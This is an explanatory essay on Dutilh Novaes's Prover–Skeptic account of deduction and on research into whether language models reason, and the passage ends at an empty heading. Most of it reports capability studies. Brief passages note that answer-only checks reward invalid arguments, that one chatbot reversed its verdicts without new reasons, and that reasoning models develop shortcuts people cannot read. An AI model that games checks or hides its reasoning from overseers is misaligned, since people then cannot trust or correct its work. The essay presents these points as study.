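# Catarina Dutilh Novaes on whether large language models reason

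## Her account of deduction as a dialogue, 2013 to 2022

Catarina Dutilh Novaes is a philosopher of logic and argumentation at Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam. Her best-known view is that deduction, reasoning in which true premises guarantee the conclusion, began as a special kind of dialogue and largely remains one. She developed this view in papers and blog posts during the 2010s and then in a book, *The Dialogical Roots of Deduction* (2020).

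This view of deduction bears on a newer dispute about whether large language models (LLMs), the kind of system behind ChatGPT, can reason. An LLM learns from very large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and its makers usually train it further to answer users. When asked for an argument, it writes premises, intermediate steps and a conclusion, and the conclusion often does follow. Some people doubt that this is reasoning, because a program trained on millions of arguments might write text that looks like an argument without checking whether the steps hold. Others reply that a system that gets unfamiliar problems right is reasoning, however it was trained. The disagreement is partly about facts, mainly how well LLMs do on problems unlike those in their training text, and partly about what reasoning is. A theory of deduction can help with the second question, at least for one kind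 of reasoning.

### What makes an argument deductive

Dutilh Novaes opens the book with a simple argument: all dogs are animals, and Fido is a dog, so Fido is an animal. She finds three features in arguments of this kind. The most familiar is necessary truth-preservation, which means there is no counterexample, or case in which the premises are true and the conclusion is false. Extra information therefore cannot undermine a valid deduction. Learning that Fido is old or brown only narrows the range of cases under consideration, and the conclusion already held in all of them. New information can undermine most everyday reasoning, however. We might reasonably guess that a street is wet because it rained, then abandon that guess when we see a street-cleaning truck.

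The next feature in her account is perspicuity, meaning the steps are clear enough for the audience to follow and check. If someone stated the basic axioms of arithmetic and then concluded Fermat's Last Theorem in a single step, the inference would have no counterexample, since Andrew Wiles proved the theorem in the 1990s. But nobody would accept it as a proof, because it doesn't show how the theorem follows from the axioms. How small the steps must be depends on the reader, so a journal article can skip steps that a textbook has to spell out.

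She thinks the feature of deduction that philosophers notice least is belief-bracketing, which means setting aside what one believes about the premises and conclusion to judge whether the conclusion follows. For example, if every cow is blue and anything blue consists of stone, it follows that every cow consists of stone. This argument is valid, but she expects a class of high-school students to be mildly indignant at it.

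She deliberately leaves logical form off the list. Dutilh Novaes regards patterns such as "all A are B, x is an A, so x is a B" as convenient devices for keeping track of validity over a limited range of arguments. She denies that they explain validity, contrary to the common view that the Fido argument is valid because it fits this pattern.

### Prover and Skeptic

Her shortest full statement of the dialogue is a blog post, *A precis of the dialogical account of deduction* (2015). The dialogue has two fictitious participants, Prover and Skeptic. Prover wants to establish a conclusion and begins by asking Skeptic to grant some premises. She then puts forward further statements that she claims follow from what he has granted. Skeptic does less, but he has three moves: granting a premise, offering a counterexample to a step, or asking for clarification when a step goes by too quickly.

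Each move accounts for one of the features. People in a debate routinely grant claims for the sake of argument and draw out the consequences of an opponent's commitments without sharing them. Belief-bracketing is therefore ordinary in a debate, though it is odd when one person attempts it alone. Necessary truth-preservation comes from the competition between Prover and Skeptic. Skeptic will use any information he can find against her, so Prover wants steps that nothing can defeat. If every step is like that, she has what game theorists call a winning strategy, which means she prevails whatever Skeptic does.

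Competition cannot explain perspicuity, though. A Prover who cared only about winning would take the biggest leaps she could, as in the one-step "proof" of Fermat's theorem. Proofs come in small steps because Prover and Skeptic are also cooperating to find out whether the conclusion follows and, if possible, why. Dutilh Novaes compares this to a trial, where prosecution and defense oppose each other but share the aim of doing justice.

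This mixture separates her from earlier philosophers who modeled logic as a game, notably Paul Lorenzen and Jaakko Hintikka. Mendonça (2021), in *Book Review*, reports that Dutilh Novaes thinks they described purely adversarial games and never explained why anyone would want to win one. Her own position seems to have moved toward cooperation. In the 2015 post, Skeptic wins if he produces a counterexample. In the book, on Mendonça's account, Skeptic no longer wins when Prover loses, and he is willing to be convinced, though not by just any argument.

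In a dialogue version of the Fido argument, Prover asks Skeptic to grant that all dogs are animals and that Fido is a dog. Skeptic grants both, although he has never met Fido. Prover then states that Fido is an animal, and Skeptic looks for a case in which both premises hold and the conclusion fails. There is none, because Fido cannot be a dog and fall outside the animals if every dog is an animal. Skeptic might suggest that Fido is a disguised automaton, a possibility that Dutilh Novaes mentions in passing, but then Fido is not a dog and Skeptic has taken back a premise. He can still ask why the conclusion follows. Prover answers that "all dogs" includes Fido, and it is hard to see how she could make the step any smaller.

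With the second premise and the conclusion swapped, Prover asks Skeptic to grant that all dogs are animals and that Fido is an animal, and concludes that Fido is a dog. Skeptic answers with a cat named Fido. The premises are true of the cat and the conclusion is false, so the step fails. Prover cannot defend it by pointing out that the Fido next door is a dog, because one possible counterexample is enough to refute the inference. Adding the premise that Fido barks makes the conclusion more likely, but Skeptic can then answer with a sea lion, which also barks. Someone who knows the dog next door may well accept the swapped argument because its conclusion is true, a mistake that belief-bracketing prevents.

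### How Skeptic disappears

Published proofs do not read like dialogues, because only Prover speaks in them. Dutilh Novaes replies that the deductive method has absorbed Skeptic's role. Skeptic's demands that every step be immune to counterexamples and clear to its intended audience are now rules that Prover has to follow. Drawing on the historian Reviel Netz, she traces this change in Greek mathematics from spoken exchanges, such as the one in Plato's *Meno* where Socrates shows how to double a square, to the written proofs of Euclid's *Elements*.

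A similar process happens within a single life, as a person learns to play both Prover and Skeptic alone, in thought. Dutilh Novaes describes this as internalization, an idea she takes from the psychologist Lev Vygotsky. On her account, someone who works through the Fido argument in silence is still holding a dialogue and plays both parts.

Rohan French, a colleague on her research project in Groningen, used a formal version of the game to study how much of Skeptic's role Prover can take over. His *Prover-Skeptic Games and Logical Pluralism* works through an example in which a student called Penelope claims that "if p then r" follows from "if p then q" and "if q then r". Her friend Scott grants the two premises, grants p as well, and demands r. Penelope says she can get r if he grants q. When he asks why he should grant q, she says she can get it from p, and when he asks why he should grant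 p, she answers that he did so at the start.

French proves that, for statements built only with "if … then", the claim under attack completely determines Skeptic's challenge. Skeptic grants all the "if" parts and demands whatever is left. His moves take no creativity, so Prover can make them for him, and she has a winning strategy exactly when the rules of the matching logic yield a proof. The result is neat but narrow, because this Skeptic only asks for grounds and never has to think of a counterexample such as a cat named Fido. French notes that his Skeptic is more tolerant than the account calls for, since Prover always has a reply and Skeptic can never beat her in a finite number of moves.

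### A learned practice

Dutilh Novaes thinks the evidence is against the common assumption among philosophers that everybody deduces, which she treats as an empirical claim. Since the 1960s, psychologists have found that people do poorly on deductive tasks and make systematic errors. People tend to call an argument valid when they find its conclusion believable and invalid when they don't, although the argument's actual validity also has some influence on their judgments.

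Schooling also seems to matter. In the 1930s the psychologist Alexander Luria told unschooled peasants in Uzbekistan that every bear in the snowy Far North is white and that Novaya Zemlya lies in that region, then asked what color its bears are. One man protested that he could not say because he had never seen them. The interviewer asked him to go by the words alone and got the same answer. The man was reasoning from a sensible rule about not vouching for what he had not seen, but he would not take the premises at face value. Dutilh Novaes suspects that people need specific training to do so. In a 2013 paper, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dialogical Logic*, she linked performance in such experiments to familiarity with school tests, which teach people what a questioner of this sort expects.

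Someone who believes in an inborn faculty for deduction could say that people have the competence but perform badly, much as fluent speakers make grammatical slips. She finds this unconvincing because the gap between competence and performance looks so much larger for deduction than for language.

She argues instead that deduction is a product of culture. In her account, debate in a democratic city like Athens helped cause the rise of deductive mathematics. The same background produced the question-and-answer contests from which Aristotle built the first full theory of deduction known to historians. India and China had sophisticated traditions of their own but did not arrive at such a theory, at least early on. Peregrin (2022), in *Catarina Dutilh Novaes*, a review of the book, notes that she classes deductive reasoning as a "cognitive gadget", the psychologist Cecilia Heyes's term for a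 mental skill that people learn from their culture rather than inherit genetically.

She also cites experiments in which people came much closer to the standards of deduction when they worked on problems in groups, and calls this a partial vindication. The result fits her account well, but it would also fit any theory in which people check others' reasons better than their own, including theories in which that ability is innate.

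### Rules for debate

Dutilh Novaes (2015), in *A dialogical, multi-agent account of the normativity of logic*, claims that if deduction is at root a practice between people, its rules may not be rules for thinking at all. It has long been difficult to say what logic requires of a believer. Suppose a woman believes that all dogs are animals and that Fido is a dog. Usually she will believe that Fido is an animal, but if she hears gears turning inside him, she may do better to stop believing that he is a dog. Logic does not settle which belief she should give up. She also has no duty to believe every consequence of her beliefs. The philosopher Gilbert Harman criticized the idea that logic sets norms for thought and belief, and Dutilh Novaes agrees with him.

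She then moves the norms from private belief to debate. Philosophers look for "bridge principles", which connect the fact that something follows with what somebody ought to do. These are notoriously hard to state for private belief, but she argues that they become compelling for debates of a special kind. The Fido dialogue shows why this is plausible. Unlike the woman alone with her beliefs, Skeptic has granted both premises to someone else, and he has no counterexample. If he understands the step and still refuses the conclusion, he is breaking the rules of the debate.

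### Objections

A reader of the 2015 post asked whether the account concerns the origins of proof or its nature. The reader wrote that a historical claim needs more evidence and might tell us little about proof today, while a claim about what proof is would be false if taken literally and not much more than a heuristic if taken loosely. Dutilh Novaes replied that the origins of a thing influence its nature, and that a proof "is and is not a dialogue". A proof no longer has two active participants, but it keeps enough of the old dialogue to be called one in a weak sense. She defends the account better in the book, where she presents the whole case as an inference to the best explanation. The Greek history, the experiments and the habits of working mathematicians each lend it limited support, and they give stronger support together. The strength of this argument depends on whether a rival account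 could explain as much.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points to a different weakness. In formal logic, a Prover who is careful enough to leave no gaps does not need Skeptic. On her account, though, being that careful is what it means to have internalized him. The encyclopedia also observes that the formal version of the dialogue takes its rules from existing systems such as natural deduction, a standard set of rules for words like "if" and "and". This is harder to answer, because the dialogue may then explain why people came to want steps that preserve truth without explaining why these particular steps do. Peregrin quotes her conceding that there may never be a fully convincing account of deductive necessity.

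Dutilh Novaes holds that valid arguments give no new information, because the premises already contain the conclusion. Mendonça objects that learning that an argument is valid does give us information about how its sentences are related, and that anyone keeping score of speakers' commitments needs this information. She could probably accept his point without changing much else, since she already says that chains of easy steps can lead to conclusions that are far from trivial, and in the 2015 post she describes new, verified mathematical knowledge as the common goal of Prover and Skeptic.

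Peregrin objects to Dutilh Novaes's treatment of Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber, who also think that reasoning is fundamentally social. He reads her as attributing to them the view that impartial, truth-seeking argument is a biological adaptation. On his reading, they say this only about the skill of defending one's own side and finding faults in the other, and they think impartial argument can emerge when two people with this skill argue. Even with this correction, she still disagrees with them about the underlying abilities, which they think are genetic and she thinks people learn. But the two theories are closer than she allows, and the group experiments provide little evidence for one over the other.

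The account is also limited to deduction. In *Deduction as a dialogical device*, a review in *Metascience*, Stovall remarks that it leaves open whether induction, analogy and inference to the best explanation have dialogical roots too. A system might be bad at deduction and still reason in one of those ways.

### What the account leaves open for machines

Dutilh Novaes anticipates another objection, that truth-preservation alone makes something a deduction and the other two features only make it a good one. She answers that this is partly a matter of terminology, and that she chose the wider definition because she cares about what deduction does for the people who use it. The choice of definition matters more for machines. On the narrow definition, a program that gets from "Fido is a dog" to "Fido is an animal" has made a deduction, regardless of what produced the step.

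It might on the wider one. On her account, people learn to deduce by granting each other premises for the sake of argument, standing by them afterwards and conceding when no counterexample turns up. Yet she also holds that Skeptic's role can be built into the method, and French has shown that part of that role takes no imagination. This leaves open whether a reasoner must take part in the practice or need only produce moves that withstand a Skeptic's objections.

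## ChatGPT and the question of whether it reasons, 2023 to 2024

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and people soon began giving it logic puzzles and arguing about what its answers showed. No post on language models from Dutilh Novaes's blog was available to consult. Others mostly argued about whether ChatGPT's steps would survive a Skeptic's objections at all, and whether it could produce such steps for problems that were new to it. These questions are easier than the one her account leaves open. Melanie Mitchell wrote in *Can Large Language Models Reason?* that when an LLM appears to reason, it may really be reasoning abstractly, or it may be relying on something less robust, such as memorized training text.

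### What a wrong answer can show

An early example in *No worries yet* (2023) is a puzzle adapted from the logician Raymond Smullyan. On an island, knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie. A visitor asks an islander, A, which he is, but can't make out the reply. Another islander, B, says that A called himself a knave, and a third, C, says that B is lying. The task is to work out whether C is a knight or a knave.

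Nobody on the island can call himself a knave, because a knight would be lying and a knave would be telling the truth. So B's report is false, C was right to call it a lie, and C is a knight. ChatGPT identified C correctly in two of four attempts, which is what random guessing would average. Even in those two attempts, its explanation was circular or contained a step that did not follow. Four attempts are very few, but they illustrate a problem with grading only final answers, since ChatGPT would have scored 50% without giving one good argument.

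For this reason, Arkoudas (2023) insisted on reading the explanations in *GPT-4 Can't Reason*. He gave GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, 21 simple problems from many areas. He made up most of them and altered the rest so that GPT-4 would be less likely to recognize them. One of the altered problems was Wason's selection task, in which people choose which cards to turn over to test a rule. GPT-4 solved none of the 21, and Arkoudas concluded that it was "utterly incapable of reasoning".

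He did not base his conclusion on a general argument about LLMs. He pointed out that, by a theorem, no algorithm can solve every reasoning problem, so no LLM can either. But he granted that people can't either, and that the problems people face often have structure that makes them easier. He thought it implausible that an LLM-based system would ever reason as well as an average engineer, but he would not rule it out in advance. He thought the only way to find out was to test particular systems.

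An obvious objection to Arkoudas's conclusion is that people also make mistakes, sometimes from carelessness or misreading the question, and nobody infers that they can't reason. Arkoudas answered that untrained people often can't reason reliably, much as most people who sing in the shower can't sing well. Dutilh Novaes would probably agree about deduction, since she thinks it takes training. Arkoudas also argued that GPT-4's mistakes weren't slips, which a trained person usually corrects promptly. He thought they showed that it lacked basic concepts, such as what it is for one statement to follow from others. If a person made such errors consistently under repeated questioning, he would suspect that any impressive answers elsewhere came from memorization or cheating.

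That last step is the weakest part of the argument. It is reasonable for people, because someone who can do hard logic can nearly always do easy logic. It is much less clear that this holds for an LLM, which might fail at elementary problems and solve harder ones by legitimate means. Also, 21 problems chosen by one person are a small sample. His results are good evidence for a narrower claim, that GPT-4 was unreliable at elementary deduction in 2023 and that its explanations could not be trusted.

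Some philosophers drew an even stronger conclusion from failures of rationality. *Why ChatGPT Doesn't Think* (2024) argues that if ChatGPT thinks, it is an irrational thinker, because it does not respond correctly to its evidence. The paper also holds that thinkers are by nature rational, and concludes that ChatGPT does not think. This argument depends on how rational a thinker has to be. A high standard may exclude many people too, given the results of psychological experiments on deduction. If the standard is low enough to include them, ChatGPT's failures have to be worse than theirs or different in kind, and a list of wrong answers won't establish that.

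### Familiar puzzles with changed details

A better test is to take a puzzle that a system gets right and change details that don't affect the logic, such as giving the visitor another name or turning the island into a prison. Someone who understands why C is a knight will still get the answer, but someone who has memorized the solution may not. We can't tell them apart using the original puzzle, because both would solve it.

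In January 2024, the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, published a test of this sort in *Testing the cognitive limits of large language models*. The puzzle required reasoning about what other people know and about what would have happened if things had been different. The LLM performed flawlessly on the original wording, which was available on the internet, but poorly once the researchers changed incidental details. They took this to suggest that the model lacked a true understanding of the logic, and they advised caution about using LLMs for economic analysis that demands rigorous reasoning.

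This is stronger evidence than a wrong answer alone, because memorization would explain the pattern of successes and failures. If the LLM had solved the original by working through it, the changes should have made little difference. But this is only one puzzle, and there is a less drastic explanation. People who know a famous riddle sometimes give the famous answer to an altered version because they recognize it and stop reading carefully. An LLM might likewise fail on the altered puzzle because the memorized solution interferes, yet be able to solve an unfamiliar puzzle of the same difficulty. Adding such a puzzle to the test would check this. If the LLM failed that too, the case against reasoning would be considerably stronger.

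Some changes of detail also affect how believable the conclusion is. Psychologists call the human tendency to judge arguments by their believability a content effect. *Are you Talking Logic to Me?* (Abi Akl, Gandon and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2022 study in which Dasgupta and colleagues reported that language models show human-like content effects. A model with this tendency would be likely to reject Dutilh Novaes's valid argument that all cows are made of stone. This is perhaps to be expected of a system trained on human writing, since people mostly argue for things they believe.

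Content effects complicate the argument from failure because they make an LLM's errors look more like ours, so it is harder to say that nobody who reasons would make them. But Dutilh Novaes counts belief-bracketing as part of deduction. One could infer from her account, though she does not claim it, that a model with a strong content effect is bad at deduction in particular, as untrained people are. The problem remained in 2026. Abi Akl and colleagues also cite a shared research task from that year on separating content from formal reasoning, and an attempt by Valentino and colleagues to reduce content effects by adjusting a model's internal activations.

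### Where these failures stood in 2026

Abi Akl and colleagues tested whether the way a problem is written affects how well small language models solve it. They used two collections of what they call syllogisms, one of 1,204 problems and one of 301. The model had to label each conclusion true, false or unknown based on the given premises. For example, if every square is four-sided and everything four-sided is a shape, it is true that every square is a shape. A conclusion is "unknown" when the premises don't settle it. Knowing that Fido is an animal, for instance, doesn't settle whether Fido is a dog.

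They wrote the problems in English and in several formal notations, then trained two sizes of the model Flan-T5 on some of the problems and tested them on others. They report F1, a score from 0 to 1 that falls when a model uses a label wrongly or fails to use it where it belongs. On the smaller collection, the larger model scored 0.688 in English and 0.460 in a terse algebraic notation. The smaller model scored higher in the algebra (0.350) than in English (0.126). The logic was the same in both notations, so the differences must come from how easily each model learned each notation. The test set for these figures had only 61 problems.

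Other models got no training on the problems. Gemma 2, a small model from Google, scored 0.353 in English on the same collection, and 0.464 when the prompt gave the type of syllogism, its definition and an example. This extra information lowered its score in some of the formal notations. A small Llama model from Meta scored below 0.05 in several notations. Random guessing among three labels would score roughly 0.3, so the model was probably failing to give usable answers, and its score may be a poor measure of its logical ability. These results are not evidence about the strongest models of 2026, because all the models without extra training had fewer than 10 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training.

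Arkoudas returned to the subject with evidence on much larger models. Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026), in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, introduced ProofGrid, a set of 15 tasks, and used it to evaluate 24 models released from late 2024 onward. The models write proofs, check them, and reconstruct missing parts. A program then verifies the results, so models get no credit for guessing the right conclusion after a bad argument. The program also tolerates minor slips in notation and finds the first substantive error, which helps distinguish clerical mistakes from logical ones.

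The problems use only symbols, with no subject matter that a model could have learned about in training. On a task of writing proofs in simple propositional logic, the logic of words like "and" and "if", GPT-4.1 scored 35%, DeepSeek 3.1 scored 49% and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 94%. The same three models scored within four points of each other on MATH 500, a widely used set of math problems. OpenAI's o4-mini scored 99.5% on the 2025 AIME, a math competition for high-school students, but only 6% on a harder ProofGrid task, where OpenAI's o3 scored 22%.

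These models all date from 2025, so the figures don't show the limits of what LLMs could do by the end of 2026. They do show that the 2023 verdict did not hold up as a claim about LLMs in general, though Arkoudas had been careful not to make that claim. A system that writes correct proofs for 94% of a set of abstract problems is not just retrieving solutions to familiar puzzles. Arkoudas and Batzoglou found that the strongest models were often surprisingly good at planning a proof, even when they made mistakes in carrying it out. But when the paper appeared in May 2026, no model had solved its hardest tasks, and many were overconfident when asked how sure they were of their answers.

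Their most interesting finding is what they call epistemic instability. Models often put an invalid step into a proof, yet reject the same step when shown it in isolation. For example, a model might infer "p" from "if p then q" and "q", which is like concluding that Fido is a dog because he is an animal. It might then correctly call that inference invalid when asked about it separately. Even the best models showed a high degree of this instability.

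The error doesn't fit well into the distinction Arkoudas drew in 2023 between an innocent slip and a missing concept. A model that rejects the step in isolation seems to have the concept, but the error is too common to be a mere slip. Prover and Skeptic are a natural way to describe the problem. The model can do Skeptic's job when that is its only job, but often fails to do it while writing as Prover. This is an inference from Dutilh Novaes's account, which she did not devise for machines. The error also doesn't show a deep difference between models and people, since people are often better at finding holes in someone else's argument than in their own.

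ProofGrid doesn't test whether a model can set beliefs aside, which matters on Dutilh Novaes's account, because its symbols stand for nothing in particular. A model could do very well on it and still fail to reason from a premise that conflicts with belief, such as that cows are made of stone.

### Argument and interaction

*Confidently Wrong about Elementary Logic* (JSO, 2026) discusses a July 2026 exchange with a paid version of ChatGPT about a disjunctive syllogism, an argument of the form "A or B, not A, therefore B". ChatGPT failed to recognize that two statements were contradictories, although the user had explicitly stipulated that they were. It also confused whether the premises were true with whether anyone had independently shown them to be true. When the user repeatedly asked whether the argument was sound, meaning valid with true premises, ChatGPT answered with a qualified yes,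 then no, then yes again, although the user had given it no relevant new information.

A single exchange can't show how often this happens, but it does suggest a way to improve on tests in which somebody points out a model's error and observes the response. A model that accepts every objection will pass such a test, so the test should also include challenges to correct steps, which the model should stand by until it is given a counterexample. Skeptic may ask for clarification, but Prover has no reason to withdraw her claim just because Skeptic repeats a question.

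People tend to have the opposite fault. In *Can Arguments Change Minds?* (2023), Dutilh Novaes notes that philosophers like to think arguments change minds, but much evidence suggests that arguments are not very efficient at this. She writes in the abstract on PhilPeople, a directory of philosophers, that explaining this requires attention to the context of an argument, including how messages spread through networks of attention. If she is right, it would be unfair to compare ChatGPT with an imaginary person who always follows the better argument, though this is an inference and not her claim. The human fault also doesn't excuse ChatGPT's reversals, since a person who ignores good arguments and a chatbot that changes its answer without being given an argument are both failing to respond to reasons.

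Dutilh Novaes also wrote *Beyond Single-Mindedness* with 27 others (January 2023, according to the University of St Andrews' *Prof Catarina Dutilh Novaes*). Experimenters often study people alone because they regard social interaction as a complication. The paper explores the more radical view that interaction is part of what makes up cognition.

Most of the tests described above also study LLMs alone. Extending the paper's view to LLMs is again an inference, and it raises problems for both sides of the dispute. If a user spots a gap in a proof and ChatGPT then repairs it, the user has acted as Skeptic, so the repaired proof is poor evidence that ChatGPT could have produced it without help. But a good tutor helps a student in the same way, and we don't usually say that the student took no part in the reasoning.

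## Reasoning models and computer-checked proofs, 2024 to 2026

Reasoning models are LLMs that write out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. In these steps they may try an approach, notice a problem and start again, and they can sometimes find gaps in their own proofs without a user's help. The first was OpenAI's o1, from 2024. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) reports that a general-purpose reasoning model from OpenAI solved a famous open problem in mathematics in a single attempt in May 2026. The essay still describes the science of AI "reasoning" as far from settled.

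### What changed after the first ChatGPT

In *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!*, Kempt and Lavie (2026) describe how developers train reasoning models. Training starts with an LLM that has learned to predict text. Developers show it problems with step-by-step solutions written by people, which teaches it the format. People then rank the LLM's own solutions, and a second model learns to predict their rankings. Further training pushes the LLM toward solutions that the second model scores highly. Finally, in subjects such as math and programming, a program checks the LLM's answers or steps, and training reinforces whatever led to correct ones.

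OpenAI had already used human-written examples and rankings for the original ChatGPT, so automatic checking is the bigger change. Training an LLM only to predict text rewards a typical continuation even if it is wrong. Automatic checking gives no reward for a wrong answer, but if the program checks only the final answer, a bad argument that happens to end correctly is rewarded as much as a good one.

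Writing out steps also lets a model do more computation. An LLM can do only a limited amount before it produces each word, but it can build on what it has already written, much as people can multiply larger numbers on paper than in their heads. Kempt and Lavie cite a mathematical result by Merrill and Sabharwal that LLMs of the usual design can solve a strictly larger class of problems if they can write intermediate steps.

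### Her own work in 2025 and 2026

In her available statements from these years, Dutilh Novaes does not discuss reasoning models. In August 2025 she used the social network Bluesky to advertise a PhD position in a project on how disruptive technologies, including AI and the Internet, affect society, politics and knowledge. That summer she also announced two papers that develop her account of proof. One compares it with the work of the philosopher Imre Lakatos, and the other extends it to diagrams.

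In the same month, she sent her publisher the final typescript of her next book, *Reason and Power in Argumentation* (2026). A Swedish bookseller still listed it as forthcoming, with a publication date of November 30, 2026, so it is unclear whether it came out on time. The book is about how power, conflicts of interest and people's cognitive limits affect argument, and the publisher's description does not mention AI. She probably finished it too early to cover the mathematical results of 2026.

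### Two views of what the models do

Højer (2025), in *On the Notion that Language Models Reason*, argues that researchers should stop using the word "reasoning" for what LLMs do. He finds that most definitions describe reasoning as thinking about something logically and systematically to reach a conclusion. In his view LLMs don't fit this, because nothing in their design enforces logic. An LLM takes the text so far, up to some maximum length, gives each possible next word a probability, adds a word, and repeats. This is a Markov chain, a process in which the next state depends only on the present one.

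Højer then defines two measures of how logical such a process is. For the first, if a conclusion follows from some premises by a rule of logic, the model should give that conclusion a probability of at least 1 − δ, with δ as small as possible. If a model reads that all dogs are animals and that Fido is a dog, and gives "Fido is an animal" a probability of 0.97, then δ is 0.03 in this case. The second measure is how much the model's predictions shift when someone changes a logically irrelevant detail. If renaming the dog Rex lowers the probability to 0.90, the predictions have shifted by at least 0.07. Training on text may lower both numbers, but it does not guarantee that either reaches zero. Højer therefore prefers the word "inference", in the statistical sense of generalizing from a sample.

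Even a small chance of error at each step matters in a long proof. A 100-step proof has only about a 37% chance of being entirely correct if each step has a 99% chance of being correct, errors are independent, and nobody corrects them.

Højer's description of LLMs as Markov chains cannot show that they are illogical, because it also fits any computer with a fixed amount of memory, including one running a proof checker, a program that verifies every step of a formally written proof. His stronger point is that LLMs learn to produce likely text and have no guarantee of consistency. But this describes the first stage of training better than the last, which also rewards correct answers. He is correct that such rewards still don't guarantee consistency, though decades of experiments on deduction have shown that people have no such guarantee either. His paper reports no experiments of its own, but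 he plans to train small models on data whose logical structure he controls.

Kempt and Lavie conclude the opposite. They define reasoning as the ability to solve problems or produce new information through one's own intellectual capacity, which they think can be purely a matter of behavior. Children learn to reason partly by imitating others, and adults use shortcuts whose principles they don't understand. If imitation is enough for people, a model that imitates thinking through a problem and corrects itself along the way is also reasoning. Kempt and Lavie would therefore retire the phrase "stochastic parrot", which Bender and colleagues introduced in 2021 for systems that recombine words without understanding them. They still consider this kind of reasoning brittle and lacking in common sense.

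The weak point in Kempt and Lavie's definition is "intellectual capacity". A pocket calculator solves problems and gives its user new information, but few people would say that it reasons. Kempt and Lavie seem to rely on self-correction to distinguish the models from a calculator, so the distinction depends largely on whether the models really correct themselves.

Neither paper discusses the dialogical account, but each shares a premise with it. Like Dutilh Novaes, Højer requires a good deduction to hold without exception, whatever its subject, but he looks for logic in the mechanism that produces the text. She thinks that people learn deduction from their culture, so on her view a lack of built-in logic can't disqualify a model. Kempt and Lavie share her premise that people learn to reason from other people. But they count solving the problem as enough, while she also requires that the steps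 be clear to an audience and that the reasoner set beliefs aside. Kempt and Lavie mention that people learn to evaluate their steps partly through scrutiny from others, and that users usually can't step in while a model is reasoning. They treat this lack of scrutiny as one source of error, while Dutilh Novaes thinks deduction itself comes from such scrutiny.

Her account also suggests a reply to an objection that Kempt and Lavie take seriously. Felin and Holweg argued in 2024 that LLMs have no experience of the world, so they can't form expectations about causes and can't strictly deduce anything. But the man in Luria's interviews had plenty of experience, and he failed to deduce the color of the bears because he insisted on relying on it. If deduction requires setting experience aside, lacking experience is a strange reason to say that a system can't deduce.

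Experience probably matters more for abduction than for deduction. Abduction means inferring a plausible explanation for an observation. Floridi, Morley and colleagues (2025), in *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?*, examine how LLM output resembles human abduction although it comes from a process that involves chance. Dutilh Novaes's account of deduction doesn't settle the question for abduction.

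### Is there a Skeptic in the chain of thought?

Suppose a reasoning model has to judge the swapped argument that Fido is a dog because he is an animal. Its chain of thought might first accept the argument, then mention that cats are animals too, and then reject it, as Skeptic would.

The best case for calling this an internalized Skeptic combines Kempt and Lavie's argument about self-correction with Dutilh Novaes's idea that people learn to play both parts alone. The combination is an inference, since neither she nor they make it. The models' training roughly parallels how people learn. At first, people ranked a model's solutions and programs marked its answers wrong. Later, the model found some of its errors without them.

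The strongest argument against this view is that the written objection may not affect the answer. Højer cites a 2025 study by Stechly and colleagues in which chains of thought improved performance on some tasks even when their content was invalid. Kempt and Lavie cite a 2024 finding by Pfau and colleagues that meaningless filler could replace the written steps on some tasks with the same result. In such cases the model benefits from the extra computation, regardless of what the words mean. Højer takes the improvement as a sign of more accurate statistical inference, and does not discuss Skeptic. Applying these findings to Skeptic is again an inference, but a fairly direct one, because the remark about cats only looks like an objection if it makes no difference to the answer.

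These findings show only that the words sometimes don't matter. Researchers could test a particular case by replacing the remark about cats with irrelevant text of the same length. If the model then fails to correct its mistake, the objection contributed to the original correction. They could also insert an invalid step into the chain and see whether the model detects it. Arkoudas and Batzoglou found that models often write steps they would reject in isolation, which suggests that many models would miss it.

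If the objection does change the answer, the model seems to have done Skeptic's work on that problem. It is less clear that the model has internalized Skeptic in the sense Dutilh Novaes takes from Vygotsky, because that kind of internalization starts with dialogue between people. A program that marks an answer wrong doesn't offer counterexamples or ask for clarification. Training on such marks rewards correct answers but gives little incentive for clear reasoning. Kempt and Lavie report signs that reasoning models already develop shortcuts that people can't read. A chain of reasoning full of these shortcuts might contain no errors and still fail her requirement of perspicuity.

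### An LLM that plays Skeptic for a person

It may be easier to give an LLM only one of the two roles. Allen's *Elenchus* (2026) does this with a system that builds knowledge bases, which are collections of statements and their relations, organized so that software can use them. A human expert develops and defends a position, as Prover does, and an LLM challenges it, as Skeptic does. Allen cites Dutilh Novaes's book and her paper on Lakatos as the source of this structure. The LLM's role is not to defeat the expert, who can end up with any position that is coherent.

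The expert begins by asserting some statements and perhaps denying others. The LLM looks for "tensions", combinations that it classifies as impossible to hold coherently. If the expert asserted that Fido is a dog and denied that he is an animal, for example, the LLM would flag the clash. The expert could then withdraw a statement, reword one, or reject the challenge. If the expert concedes, the system records that being a dog implies being an animal; otherwise it drops the challenge. The system also keeps a public record of every move, so anyone can trace an implication back to the exchange that produced it.

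Allen tried the system in a single session on part of PROV-O, a web standard for recording where data came from. The expert had co-edited the family of specifications that includes PROV-O. The LLM drew 10 initial statements from a 350-word passage and raised seven challenges. One challenge was about what happens when an "entity", defined as a thing with fixed aspects, changes. The expert answered that what counts as the same entity depends on context. The expert withdrew one claim during the session, which ended with 19 statements and nine implications. Six of the seven challenges matched problems in a published history of the standard's design, reconstructed from 8,820 emails and other records.

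This is decent evidence that an LLM can raise relevant objections, but weaker evidence that the LLM found them by thinking about the passage, because the standard and its history were public and may have been in its training data. Allen says the session did not test whether the system can find problems that are new to an expert. He also points out that the expert can reject a bad challenge but cannot notice a challenge the LLM failed to raise.

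Allen gives too much weight to a further check with an automated reasoner. The check showed, for instance, that adding a premise can defeat an implication, and he matches this to decisions in the standard's design. But his definitions count an implication between different statements as holding only if the expert accepted exactly that combination, so adding almost any premise will defeat it, regardless of the standard's content.

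The same feature means that Elenchus doesn't produce deductions in Dutilh Novaes's sense, since extra information can't undermine those. Also, in her dialogue a counterexample refutes Prover's step whether or not Prover accepts it, while in Allen's the expert always makes the final decision, which is sensible when the Skeptic is an LLM that may be wrong.

### Proofs that convince and explain

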